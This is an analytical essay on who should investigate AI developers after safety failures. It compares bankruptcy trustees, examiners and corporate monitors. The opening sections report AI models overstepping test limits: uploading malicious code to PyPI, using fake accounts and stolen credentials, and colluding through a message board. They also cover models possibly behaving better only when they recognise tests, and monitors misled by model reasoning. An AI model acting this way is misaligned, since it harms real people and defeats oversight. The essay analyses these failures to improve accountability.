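Anthropic's analysis of intrusions by its own models is a partial counterexample. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. This explanation was fairly comfortable for Anthropic because it put most of the problem in the test setup. Anthropic withdrew it in September. It now thought its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

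The change followed a careful study of the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence it had received during the run, one piece per copy. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised this about 1% of the time in the original run. When the researchers altered the record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, it became more likely to admit that it might do harm but did not change its behaviour much. It abandoned the malicious upload only when they told it outright that the target was live.

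A company determined to defend its first explanation would not have published this. But the explanation was only six weeks old, and METR was about to read the same transcripts and could have embarrassed the company by finding the problem first.

### Who decides what happened?

The company's choice of what to search can matter as much as its honesty about what it finds. Anthropic's July review covered only the runs in which the company believed Claude could have got online. This left out a set of runs that also turned out to have had internet access, and staff came across their transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts recorded a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. So the outside review improved the investigation before METR had published anything.

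Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. It found the same four intrusions and nothing else as severe. This is fairly good evidence that a developer can correct the scope of its own investigation, and an outsider probably couldn't have run the search without the company's help. But the company had been confident enough to publish the first count, and it was preparing for an outsider's visit when it found the mistake.

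A developer can also reach the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe and general misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably limit the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

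This difference matters after a failure. Work can resume if the system is safe because the developer fixed it, but if it is safe only because it is not very capable, the next model may not be. Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reached a similar split verdict on another part of the same document. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI-driven research was low for the models of mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. When a company both sets a threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it, it can easily decide a close call in its own favour without anyone lying.

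The clearest case of a developer and an outsider studying the same failure comes from a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one episode the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they could tell they were in a test.

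This disagreement is about whether the repair worked. If the newer models have learned better behaviour, they should also behave well outside the laboratory. But if they have learned to recognise tests, more tests of the same kind will only give false reassurance. The second opinion was valuable because the developer alone might have settled on the more flattering answer. But AISI also had a decision to defend, because it had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its usual practice at the time but no longer is.

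### When AI models read the evidence

Unlike bank examiners, investigators of AI failures also have far more material than people can read. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts in the METR and Redwood Research review were as long as about 10,000 novels. People can check samples, but they have to leave most of the reading to AI models.

Anthropic has already had trouble using AI to investigate its own models. Its July search relied on AI agents. In the wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, so a Claude model was looking for misconduct by other Claude models. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The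 company says its staff could not check every judgement its automated graders made. It is most confident in comparisons, such as how a model's behaviour changes when the evidence changes, because a grader that is too harsh or too lenient affects both sides of the comparison.

Outside reviewers are not much better off. During their six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues relied for most of the reading on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers eventually caught these mistakes, but they expect they missed others.

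The model's analysis was also sometimes too lenient toward the attackers. One analysis agent reported that an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, but did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", the message board where the attackers talked to each other. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of the model lying to them, but they could not rule it out. They also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents colluding might encourage the model to collude.

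The outside reviewers also needed OpenAI's help to use the model. Its safety filters got in the way at first, so OpenAI had to switch them off. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the reviewers could process, from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute. An investigator who had fallen out with the company could not have counted on this help.

Investigators could use a model from a different developer, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the attack with GLM-5.2. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an unrelated model may still be easily persuaded by what it reads, and the responsible developer would have to let another company's model process its confidential records. Investigators could also hide some known cases of misconduct among the transcripts and count how many the model reports. That would show roughly how much the model misses,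 but not how fairly it describes what it finds.

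## What does bankruptcy show about leaving managers in charge?

Bankruptcy courts in the United States have dealt with the same conflict between managers' knowledge and their motives for almost ninety years. Congress first required an independent trustee to take over in large cases. Forty years later, it let managers stay in charge unless someone could show a good reason to remove them.

### Why Congress let managers stay

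The trustee rule dates from 1938, when Chapter X of the bankruptcy law required a company that owed $250,000 or more to hand its daily operations and reorganisation to a trustee. According to Gover and Silverbrand, in *Improving Governance of Chapter 11 Debtors*, the rule was introduced because dishonest managers had so often caused the companies' financial trouble.

Managers could avoid the rule by filing under Chapter XI, which was designed for simpler cases and normally let them keep control. Some large companies did this. In 1978 Congress merged the two chapters into the present Chapter 11, under which managers normally stay on as a debtor in possession, with most of a trustee's powers and duties.

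By then Congress believed that most large companies failed through bad luck or honest mistakes, and that dishonest managers had often gone by the time a company filed. It wanted to save creditors the trustee's fees and the time a trustee would spend learning the business. It also thought that managers who expected to lose their jobs would put off filing. A company that waits too long may have little left to reorganise, so requiring a trustee to protect creditors could leave them with less.

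Under the 1978 law, however, a debtor in possession takes on most of a trustee's duties but not the duty to investigate the company's past conduct and report any sign of fraud or mismanagement. The reason is presumably that few managers would investigate themselves well. A committee representing unsecured creditors, who are owed money but hold no collateral, can investigate instead. If the managers refuse to bring a plausible claim against insiders because of a conflict of interest, a court may let the committee sue on the company's behalf.

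Section 1104 of the Bankruptcy Code still requires a court to appoint a trustee if an interested party asks and shows cause, such as fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement by the current managers. The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who supervises bankruptcy cases but does not run companies, can also ask. Even if nobody has done anything wrong, the court must appoint a trustee if this would serve the interests of creditors, shareholders and others with a stake in the company. However, judges treat a trustee as an extraordinary remedy and want to know that the protection is worth the cost.

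An examiner is a milder option, because management keeps running the company while the examiner investigates and reports on what went wrong. If there is no trustee, the court "shall" appoint an examiner on request when certain unsecured debts exceed $5 million. The total leaves out debts for goods, services and taxes, debts to insiders, and claims whose amount is still unsettled. Most large companies easily exceed this threshold. Some judges nevertheless treated the appointment as optional, at least until an appeal court ruled on the FTX case in 2024.

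Gover and Silverbrand, two restructuring lawyers writing after the 2008 financial crisis, thought courts used these powers too rarely. Managers' failings had helped to bring down Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers, yet each company got an examiner rather than a trustee. In such cases the examiner was often appointed late and after much litigation. Judges usually wait for someone to complain, and creditors may not want to annoy the managers who will propose how much creditors get paid. Gover and Silverbrand wanted judges to hold an early hearing in every case, to check that the company had a working board and that its managers had no serious conflicts of interest. A judge could then limit the managers' powers in doubtful cases and appoint a trustee only in the worst ones.

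### Do companies recover better without their old managers?

The best-known evidence against leaving managers in charge is *Postbankruptcy Performance and Management Turnover* (Hotchkiss, 1995), which followed 197 public companies after they came out of Chapter 11. Over 40% kept making operating losses in the next three years, and 32% went bankrupt again or had to renegotiate their debts privately. Companies tended to do worse if their pre-bankruptcy managers had stayed involved in the restructuring. Hotchkiss concludes that Chapter 11 may be biased towards keeping unprofitable companies going.

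This finding fits the study of California banks, in which new managers were quicker to write off their predecessors' loans. But a company with poor prospects may struggle to attract a good new chief executive, which would explain why the old one stayed. Trustees are rare, so most of the new managers in the sample were presumably ordinary executives whom the company's board or lenders had picked. Like the bank study, this is therefore better evidence for new managers than for a court's appointee.

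Other evidence on Chapter 11 is more positive. *Is Chapter 11 costly?* examined 459 companies that filed between 1991 and 1998 and found that their operating performance improved significantly during the process. The improvement was larger at companies with more debt and smaller where negotiations were complicated. Since managers normally keep control in Chapter 11, this counts somewhat in their favour. It is compatible with Hotchkiss's findings, which concern what happened afterwards. However, companies tend to file near their lowest point, when even a mediocre manager might achieve some recovery.

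Even when management stays in charge, individual managers often leave. The economist Stuart Gilson found in 1989 that in any given year, 52% of companies in default, in bankruptcy or privately renegotiating their debts changed at least one senior manager. *How costly is corporate bankruptcy for top executives?* covers 342 large public companies that filed for bankruptcy between the mid-1990s and 2008, and found that their chief executives left far more often than those at solvent companies. Since about 2000, lenders have had more say in these departures because they can attach conditions to the new loans that a bankrupt company needs.

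So it often doesn't take a trustee to remove the person who ruined a company. This also slightly weakens the argument that leaving managers in charge encourages them to file early. If managers have a good chance of losing their jobs anyway, the absence of a trustee can't reassure them much. Many probably file because the company has run out of money.

A direct comparison between trustees and managers would be more useful but is hard to make fairly. Courts appoint trustees in the worst cases, where someone has stolen from the company or management has stopped functioning. Companies under trustees would therefore probably do worse on average even if every trustee did an excellent job.

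Comparisons within other countries have a similar problem. In Japan, trustees have traditionally led corporate reorganisation, while civil rehabilitation usually leaves managers in place under a supervisor. But corporate reorganisation also restrains secured lenders from seizing their collateral, so the two procedures suit companies with different debts. South Korea offers a better test because it changed its rule. Since 2006, its courts have normally appointed the existing manager to run the reorganisation, unless that person's misconduct or serious mismanagement caused the failure. Lawmakers hoped the change would lead companies to file sooner. But the global financial crisis came two years later and would have increased filings under any rule.

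### When the company chooses its own independent director

Shortly before filing for bankruptcy, many American companies now add a bankruptcy expert to the board and give that person the board's power over important decisions, often including whether to sue the owners for taking money out of the business. Congress did not design this arrangement. *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors* (Ellias, Kamar and Kastiel, 2022) is the first empirical study of these appointments, which are especially common at companies that private-equity firms control. The share of Chapter 11 companies claiming to have an independent director rose from 3.7% in 2004 to 48.3% in 2019, according to *Does a Declaration of Independence Suffice*, a note on the research by the law firm Kelley Drye.

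There is a reasonable case for such directors. Most board members have never been through a bankruptcy, and the new director may have been through many. A board that knows it has a conflict of interest also seems right to hand the decision to somebody else.

The board picks the bankruptcy directors, often on the advice of the owners and their lawyers, and neither creditors nor the court approve the appointment. These directors also don't have to pass the legal test of disinterestedness that applies to the lawyers and other professionals whom a bankrupt company hires. Selbst (2026), in *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors and the Evolution of Corporate Governance*, reports that the twenty busiest directors averaged 17 cases each and that one had served in 31. A director who finds a strong case against a private-equity owner may reasonably wonder whether other owners will recommend them for future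 cases.

Selbst gives the example of Payless, a shoe retailer that filed for bankruptcy a second time in 2019. It had appointed a director to investigate whether it had claims against its private-equity owners, partly over dividends they had received. The director interviewed relatively few witnesses, did not hire an expert on whether the company had been solvent, and did not get the owners to agree to extend the deadline for suing them. When the creditors' committee tried to hire professionals for its own investigation, Payless objected.

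At Nine West, another fashion company, the court let two such directors control the investigation of its owner, Sycamore Partners. They settled the claims against Sycamore for about $100 million, though a creditors' committee objected that the claims were worth more.

In *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors*, Ellias and colleagues found that unsecured creditors in the cases they studied recovered 20% less on average when the company had appointed a bankruptcy director. They accept that there may be other explanations. For example, companies with aggressive owners might be more likely to appoint these directors and also have less money left for creditors. But they think that, given this finding, supporters of the practice should have to prove that it helps. They propose that courts treat a bankruptcy director as independent only if an overwhelming majority of the creditors whose money is at risk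 support the appointment.

After a safety failure, an AI developer could easily copy this practice by putting a respected former official on its board, asking for a report on the executives and calling the result independent. The bankruptcy evidence suggests asking who chose the investigator and who will offer them their next job, as well as whether they have worked for the company before.

### FTX and the third option

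FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how a bankrupt company can replace its leaders without a trustee. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 11 November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' deposits missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, resigned as chief executive that day and later went to prison for fraud. John J. Ray III, who had overseen the winding-up of Enron, took over. He brought in new directors, traced the money and ran the bankruptcy, with FTX as a debtor in possession.

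Management had formally stayed in charge, but nearly everyone who mattered had changed. This also made a trustee harder to justify, because the main ground for appointing one is misconduct by *current* managers. Like a trustee, Ray had no past decisions at FTX to defend, but he could keep the staff he needed and did not have to wait for a court to appoint him.

The doubts in FTX's case were about who would investigate. Bankman-Fried had agreed to Ray's appointment in his last hours in charge, and the law firm leading the bankruptcy had advised the company before its collapse. The US Trustee asked for an examiner. The bankruptcy judge refused, expecting an examiner to repeat work that Ray and others were already doing, at a possible cost of more than $100 million.

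In January 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit overruled the judge. It held that the word "shall" requires a court to appoint an examiner if someone entitled to ask does so and the company's qualifying debts exceed $5 million. The appeal judges pointed out that an examiner must be disinterested and must make the findings public, neither of which is true of a company's own investigation. But they left the scope, length and cost of the work to the bankruptcy judge. FTX's examiner then got a fairly narrow assignment, which began with reviewing investigations others had already done.

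The ruling binds bankruptcy courts in Delaware, where many large American companies file. It gives outsiders a right to an independent investigation without having to prove that the managers are dishonest, but a determined judge can still keep that investigation small.

FTX's customers did better than almost anyone had expected. Under the plan the court approved in October 2024, most would receive the full dollar value their accounts had on the day of the bankruptcy, plus interest. Ray deserves some of the credit, but rising markets also helped. For example, the new managers sold FTX's stake in Anthropic for far more than FTX had paid. Many customers were still unhappy, because they had held cryptocurrency and its price had more than tripled while they waited.

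### Character.AI and the limits of creditor protection

Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with AI characters, is the clearest example so far of an AI company going through bankruptcy after its product allegedly hurt people. Families had sued the company, claiming their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. The company filed in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

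Computing costs probably did more damage to Character.AI than the lawsuits did. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes its financial figures from a report by 404 Media, says the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026. By August, it was losing $8–9 million a month.

Character.AI's management stayed in charge as a debtor in possession, and at the start nobody had asked for a trustee or an examiner. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million of debt, but it is unclear how much would count towards the $5 million test for an examiner. Computing bills are probably debts for services, which do not count. Most personal injury claims do not count either until a court or a settlement fixes the amount. An AI developer could therefore owe its cloud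 provider a large sum and face claims from hundreds of injured users without anyone having an automatic right to an examiner.

In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company describes a plan to sell all or most of its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. A buyer gets the product without most of the seller's liabilities, and people with claims against the seller have to seek payment from the sale money instead. Buyers pay more on these terms, which is good for creditors as a group. But the new owner has less reason to care about harm the product did in the past.

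Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia gave notice of their concerns about what the buyer would get. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that the company's 48-page form contract for bidders then left out all nine conditions the group had set. By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general.

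*Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the states objected to the sale of private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Some users had discussed suicide or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists, and the buyer would also receive the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. The states said the deal would not require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI chose it.

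As a safeguard for personal data, a bankruptcy court can get advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who reports on how a sale would affect customers' privacy. The US Trustee's office asked for one in late October (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The ombudsman was appointed on 18 November, the general deadline for objecting to the sale and less than two weeks before the auction. The ombudsman's role was limited to privacy, and nobody else in the process had the job of finding out whether the chatbot was now safe for a lonely fourteen-year-old.

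The models are a harder problem because Character.AI trains them on users' conversations, so deleting a child's chats would not necessarily remove what a model had learned from them. The states asked the judge to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data from the sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, supports a pause and cites a precedent from outside bankruptcy. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any models built with data its Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13. If a bankruptcy judge imposed a similar requirement on Character.AI, it would destroy part of what creditors hoped to sell.

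The objections may have had some effect. On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform and that no accounts or data of under-18s would transfer. It denied that it was selling to a data buyer and said the new owner would keep the service running and maintain its safety and privacy standards. But the sale includes the AI models, and the announcement does not mention retraining or deleting any of them. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

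The auction did well at raising money. Smirks and Pangs opened with $10 million in cash plus some of the company's liabilities, and its winning bid was worth more than $32 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court process gave the states advance notice and a place to object, which they might not have had in a private sale. But the states had to argue for conditions on a deal that others had designed, on a timetable that suited a company running out of cash.

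### From unpaid debts to unsafe models

Congress's argument about early filing also applies to AI. A developer that expects to lose control of its business after reporting a serious failure has a reason not to report it. This incentive may be stronger than in bankruptcy, because a company that cannot pay its bills must eventually deal with its creditors, whereas a developer might hide a near miss forever. This is a good argument against automatic takeovers, but a weaker one for leaving the same executives in charge of everything, since distressed companies have often replaced their chief executives and still used Chapter 11.

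American law excuses managers from investigating themselves, which seems more directly useful. Running a company and investigating its failure require different people, and Chapter 11 can separate the two jobs without shutting the business down. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's engineers could have repaired the systems while someone like an examiner investigated the management decisions, which the outside review did not cover. The lawyers and experts OpenAI hired were closer to bankruptcy directors than to an examiner.

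Bankruptcy also relies on creditors, who have a strong reason to watch the managers. They know roughly what they are owed, and in a large case they can form a committee with its own lawyers. Frost (1998), in *The Theory, Reality, and Pragmatism of Corporate Governance in Bankruptcy Reorganizations*, explains that this oversight fails in small cases, where no creditor has enough at stake to justify the effort. A safety failure at a huge AI company can resemble a small bankruptcy in this respect. Nobody knows in advance whom the company's next model might harm, so those people cannot form a committee. Attorneys general partly filled this gap for Character.AI's users, but they could point to millions of identifiable accounts.

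The biggest problem with the comparison is that bankruptcy is about money, not safety. Hotchkiss measured losses and repeat bankruptcies, Kalay and Singhal measured operating performance, and Ellias and colleagues measured what creditors recovered. None of these measures would show whether a company had become less dangerous. A developer can also remain rich after a terrible safety failure. There may then be no bankruptcy, and any takeover would have to come from a regulator or a court acting under other powers.

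Even if a developer went bankrupt, a trustee would not necessarily be more cautious than the old managers. The trustee's main task is to preserve the company's value for those with a financial claim on it. If the company's most valuable asset were a model that had recently escaped its controls, creditors would lose money every week it stayed switched off, and the trustee would face pressure to sell it or turn it back on.

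## Do corporate monitors change how companies behave?

A corporate monitor's job is to stop a company from breaking the law again, which makes monitorships a closer comparison for an unsafe AI developer than bankruptcy. The managers stay, so the company keeps its knowledge of its own systems. The best evidence on whether monitors work comes from *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023), which compared large companies that had monitors with similar companies that did not. The companies with monitors broke the law less often while the monitor was there, but the improvement doesn't seem to have lasted.

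### How a monitorship works

A monitorship usually starts with a settlement. Prosecutors think they could convict a company but offer it a deferred or non-prosecution agreement because they worry that a conviction would hurt employees, pension funds and others who did nothing wrong. They often cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that went to trial after the Enron scandal, lost its clients and collapsed. The company typically admits responsibility and accepts a statement of facts that prosecutors can use against it if it breaks the agreement. In a deferred prosecution, prosecutors file charges in court and a judge can reject the terms, though judges rarely do. In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors file no charges and no judge reviews the terms.

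If the agreement requires a monitor, the company proposes three to five candidates and says which it prefers. Under the Criminal Division's rules, which Galeotti set out in May 2025, candidates must certify that they have no ties to the company and have not worked for it in the past two years. The company must promise not to hire the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. Prosecutors interview the candidates and can ask for others, and a committee that includes an ethics official reviews the prosecutors' choice. The division aims to complete the selection within 60 business days of signing, about three months. A monitor would arrive too late to affect a decision like OpenAI's restart in July.

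The company pays the monitor hourly rates, which the agreement caps. The monitor writes a work plan and a budget, and prosecutors must approve the cost of each phase before it begins. The monitor's team then reads documents, interviews staff and visits sites. Daily Journal's *The Secret Life of Corporate Monitors* describes a lawyer who served as a monitor twice. He met everyone from the chairman to the most junior sales staff and toured overseas plants with up to four accountants and lawyers. Both companies resisted very little because they knew they might face a trial if they did not satisfy him.

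Monitors in the study by Gallo and colleagues typically had to submit three reports to prosecutors over their term. The company usually sees the reports, but the public almost never does. Managers who think a recommendation is unnecessary can explain why. Galeotti tells prosecutors not to assume that such objections show a lack of seriousness. The company, the monitor and the prosecutors must also meet at least twice a year.

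Some older agreements gave monitors more power. In 2005 the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, charged with conspiring to commit securities fraud, accepted a monitor who could require it to take any step he thought necessary to comply with the agreement. He reported every quarter, and senior managers could read his reports only after prosecutors had. He also uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, and the chief executive lost his job.

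The average monitorship in the study lasted 31 months. At the end, company leaders must now certify, under penalty of law, that they have an effective programme to prevent the misconduct from recurring. The monitor then leaves, and the threat of prosecution ends if all has gone well.

### Fewer violations while the monitor is there

Gallo and colleagues collected 193 agreements that public companies made with the Justice Department between 2001 and 2019, 59 of which required a monitor. They tracked the companies' behaviour using a database from the nonprofit Good Jobs First, which records penalties from 47 federal agencies and lists 8,820 violations by these companies over twenty years. More than 60% of the violations concerned employment or the environment, although the most common reason for an agreement was foreign bribery. The study therefore measures how often the companies broke the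 law in general, not just whether they repeated the original offence.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change at companies with a monitor and subtracts the change at companies that had an agreement but no monitor. Simply comparing each company before and after its monitor arrived would be misleading, because a criminal investigation probably makes any company more careful for a while. Suppose, with invented numbers, that violations fall from ten a year to seven at companies with monitors, and from ten to nine at the others. The estimated effect of the monitors would be two fewer violations a year. This estimate is valid only if violations would have changed by the same amount in both groups without monitors. The two groups had similar trends before the agreements, which supports that assumption but can't prove it.

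Companies with a monitor had 18–25% fewer violations while the monitor was in place. After the monitor left, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Gallo and colleagues estimate that a monitor prevents 8 to 12 violations per company, which seems too high. They apply the percentage reduction to all 46 violations that an average company committed over twenty years, but the effect lasted only while the monitor was in place. At that rate, a company would commit about six violations in 31 months, and a monitor would prevent one or two.

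### Did the monitors cause the improvement?

Gallo and colleagues found that prosecutors were more likely to require a monitor when the financial penalty was large or the agreement demanded changes to the board, and less likely when the company had more independent directors. Reporting its own misconduct lowered a company's chance of getting a monitor by 18–22 percentage points. The companies with monitors were therefore probably in worse shape to begin with, and might have improved more only because they had more to fix.

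To make the comparison fairer, the researchers matched companies on features such as size, penalty and board independence. They also gave more weight to unmonitored companies that closely resembled the monitored ones, and separately paired companies whose agreements used similar language about compliance. Across these tests, the estimated fall in violations ranged from 18% to 32%, although the statistical evidence was weaker when they matched on language. They calculated that unmeasured differences between companies would need to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. Politics also affects who gets a monitor, which helps the comparison. The Obama administration used monitors widely and the first Trump administration pulled back, so two similar companies could get different terms because they settled in different years.

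Another possibility is that regulators watched these companies less closely because a monitor was already doing so. Gallo and colleagues checked this for the Environmental Protection Agency and found that it inspected companies with monitors about as often as those without. This check is useful, but it covers only one agency and counts inspections, not penalties.

The timing of penalties is harder to deal with. Agencies can take years to punish a violation, so some penalties imposed during a monitorship may be for earlier conduct, and some imposed after it ends may be for conduct while the monitor was there. The apparent relapse after monitors leave could therefore be partly due to this delay.

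### What remains after the monitor leaves

The table compares companies that had monitors with companies that did not, using estimates from the main tests. "Unclear" means that chance could easily explain the difference.

| Outcome | While the monitor was there | After the monitor left |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 18–25% lower | 3–10% lower, but unclear |
| Managers' talk of ethics and compliance on calls with investors | 24–28% higher | About as high, but unclear |
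| Patent applications | Unclear | About 43% lower |
| Research spending | Lower by about 1.1% of total assets | Similar, but unclear |

Gallo and colleagues conclude that companies returned to their previous levels of violations once the monitor left. This is the most natural reading, but with only 59 monitored companies they could easily have missed a small lasting benefit. Their claim that managers' commitment to ethics and compliance faded after the monitorship is weaker, because their estimate is slightly higher afterwards than during it, though less certain. That claim also relies on what chief executives tell investors, which is a poor guide to what happens in a company's daily operations.

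A less prominent result in the paper may be more useful for designing a remedy. Companies whose agreements required changes to the board had about 15% fewer violations after the agreement ended, and those that had to change their accounting controls had about 26% fewer. These estimates cover companies with and without monitors. Prosecutors chose which companies had to make the changes, so here too the changes may not have caused the difference. Still, a new board committee would plausibly do more good in the long run than a monitor who leaves after two and a half years. An AI developer's equivalent might be a permanent safety officer who can stop a training run without asking the managers in charge of it.

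The study also found more lasting improvements in managers' talk of ethics when the monitor had done the job before or stayed longer. It found no such link for violations, though the sample was small.

Monitors are expensive. Gallo and colleagues estimate that an average monitorship costs $30–50 million, including the monitor's team, or about 2% of the average company's net income. One reportedly cost $130 million. They pieced these figures together from press reports and conversations with lawyers because companies rarely publish them.

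The fall in patenting could be a larger drawback, though the evidence for it is fairly weak. The paper describes it as 43 fewer patents per company, but the underlying estimate implies 43% fewer. Gallo and colleagues suspect that companies with monitors avoided risky projects. This might mean fewer useful medicines from a drug company, but prosecutors may want extra caution from a company whose new products are dangerous. Patent counts cannot show whether such a company dropped its reckless projects or its good ones.

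### Other ways of measuring reform

Gallo and colleagues believe they were the first to test whether monitors reduce later violations. They cite earlier work by Amiram and colleagues and by Files and colleagues on why companies get monitors and what happens afterward. Other researchers have studied the broader question of whether settlements reform companies better than convictions do.

*Crime and Punishment* compares companies that made deferred or non-prosecution agreements with companies that pleaded guilty. Companies with agreements later committed less crime punished by the Justice Department and less accounting misconduct punished by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but they were more likely to violate other regulations. Whether the agreements appear to work therefore depends on which violations a researcher counts. Most of the violations in Gallo and colleagues' data are regulatory,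 so the monitors they studied might look better or worse if fewer kinds of violations were counted.

Prosecutors usually offer settlements to protect bystanders, but settlements may not do that very well either. *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* found that companies with these agreements lost sales and employees compared with companies that prosecutors took to court. Since prosecutors choose whom to settle with, this does not prove that the agreements caused the losses.

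None of these studies measures how much a violation threatened safety, so a company that stopped underpaying its staff but became more likely to cause a disaster could count as a success.

### Boeing without a monitor

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing settled a charge of conspiring to defraud the US Federal Aviation Administration. Two of its pilots had misled the agency about a flight-control system that contributed to both crashes. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and prosecutors deferred the charge for three years.

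Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor for Boeing because, according to the agreement, the misconduct was not widespread, senior managers had not facilitated it and the company had improved its compliance programme. Boeing would report on its own progress instead.

On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year 2021 agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce an adequate programme against fraud.

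A monitor probably would not have prevented the door-plug failure. The agreement was about fraud, so a monitor would have spent more time checking whether staff told regulators the truth than whether mechanics had put the bolts back. A monitor would have had a better chance of noticing the weak anti-fraud programme while Boeing still had time to fix it. Even there, Boeing's history is discouraging, because the Justice Department or the Securities and Exchange Commission had already placed a monitor in the company years before the MAX fraud (Ford and Hess, 2009).

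In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another fine of $243.6 million, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept a monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. He objected to a clause about diversity in choosing the monitor and thought the deal gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor.

Instead of rewriting those terms, prosecutors under the new administration made a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing in May 2025 that required neither a guilty plea nor a monitor. Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including more money for the victims' families, and hire an independent compliance consultant. Like a monitor, the consultant makes recommendations and reports to the government. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request, but he disagreed with the decision to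 drop it and criticised prosecutors for relying on "a consultant of its own choosing" to fix Boeing's culture.

It is too early to know whether the consultant has helped. BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reports that Boeing paid the FAA a US$3.1 million fine earlier this year. The violations dated from the months around the door-plug failure, so they are little help in judging the 2025 agreement. The fine was about a tenth of what a typical monitorship costs. The FAA's monthly cap on 737 MAX production, set after the door-plug failure, probably put more pressure on the factory than the fine did.

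Boeing is a good example of prosecutors trusting a company to reform itself and later deciding it had not. It is weaker evidence that monitors work, because nobody can know what a monitor would have achieved there.

### Too powerful or too friendly?

Companies have long complained that monitors have too much power. Reisinger (2007), in *Someone to Watch Over Me*, studied 28 agreements and described monitors as secretive, costly and able to cripple a company. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009), testimony from the US Congress's audit agency, concluded that prosecutors had followed their guidelines for choosing monitors but should explain better how they would handle disagreements between monitors and companies. The fee caps, budgets and three-way meetings in the 2025 memo largely address these complaints.

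Other critics worry that monitors are too close to the companies they watch. The company draws up the list of candidates and pays the one chosen, who may hope for similar work later. This resembles the problem with bankruptcy directors but is less severe, because prosecutors can reject the company's preferred candidates and the company cannot dismiss a monitor as it might an auditor. A monitor who wants another appointment also has to satisfy prosecutors.

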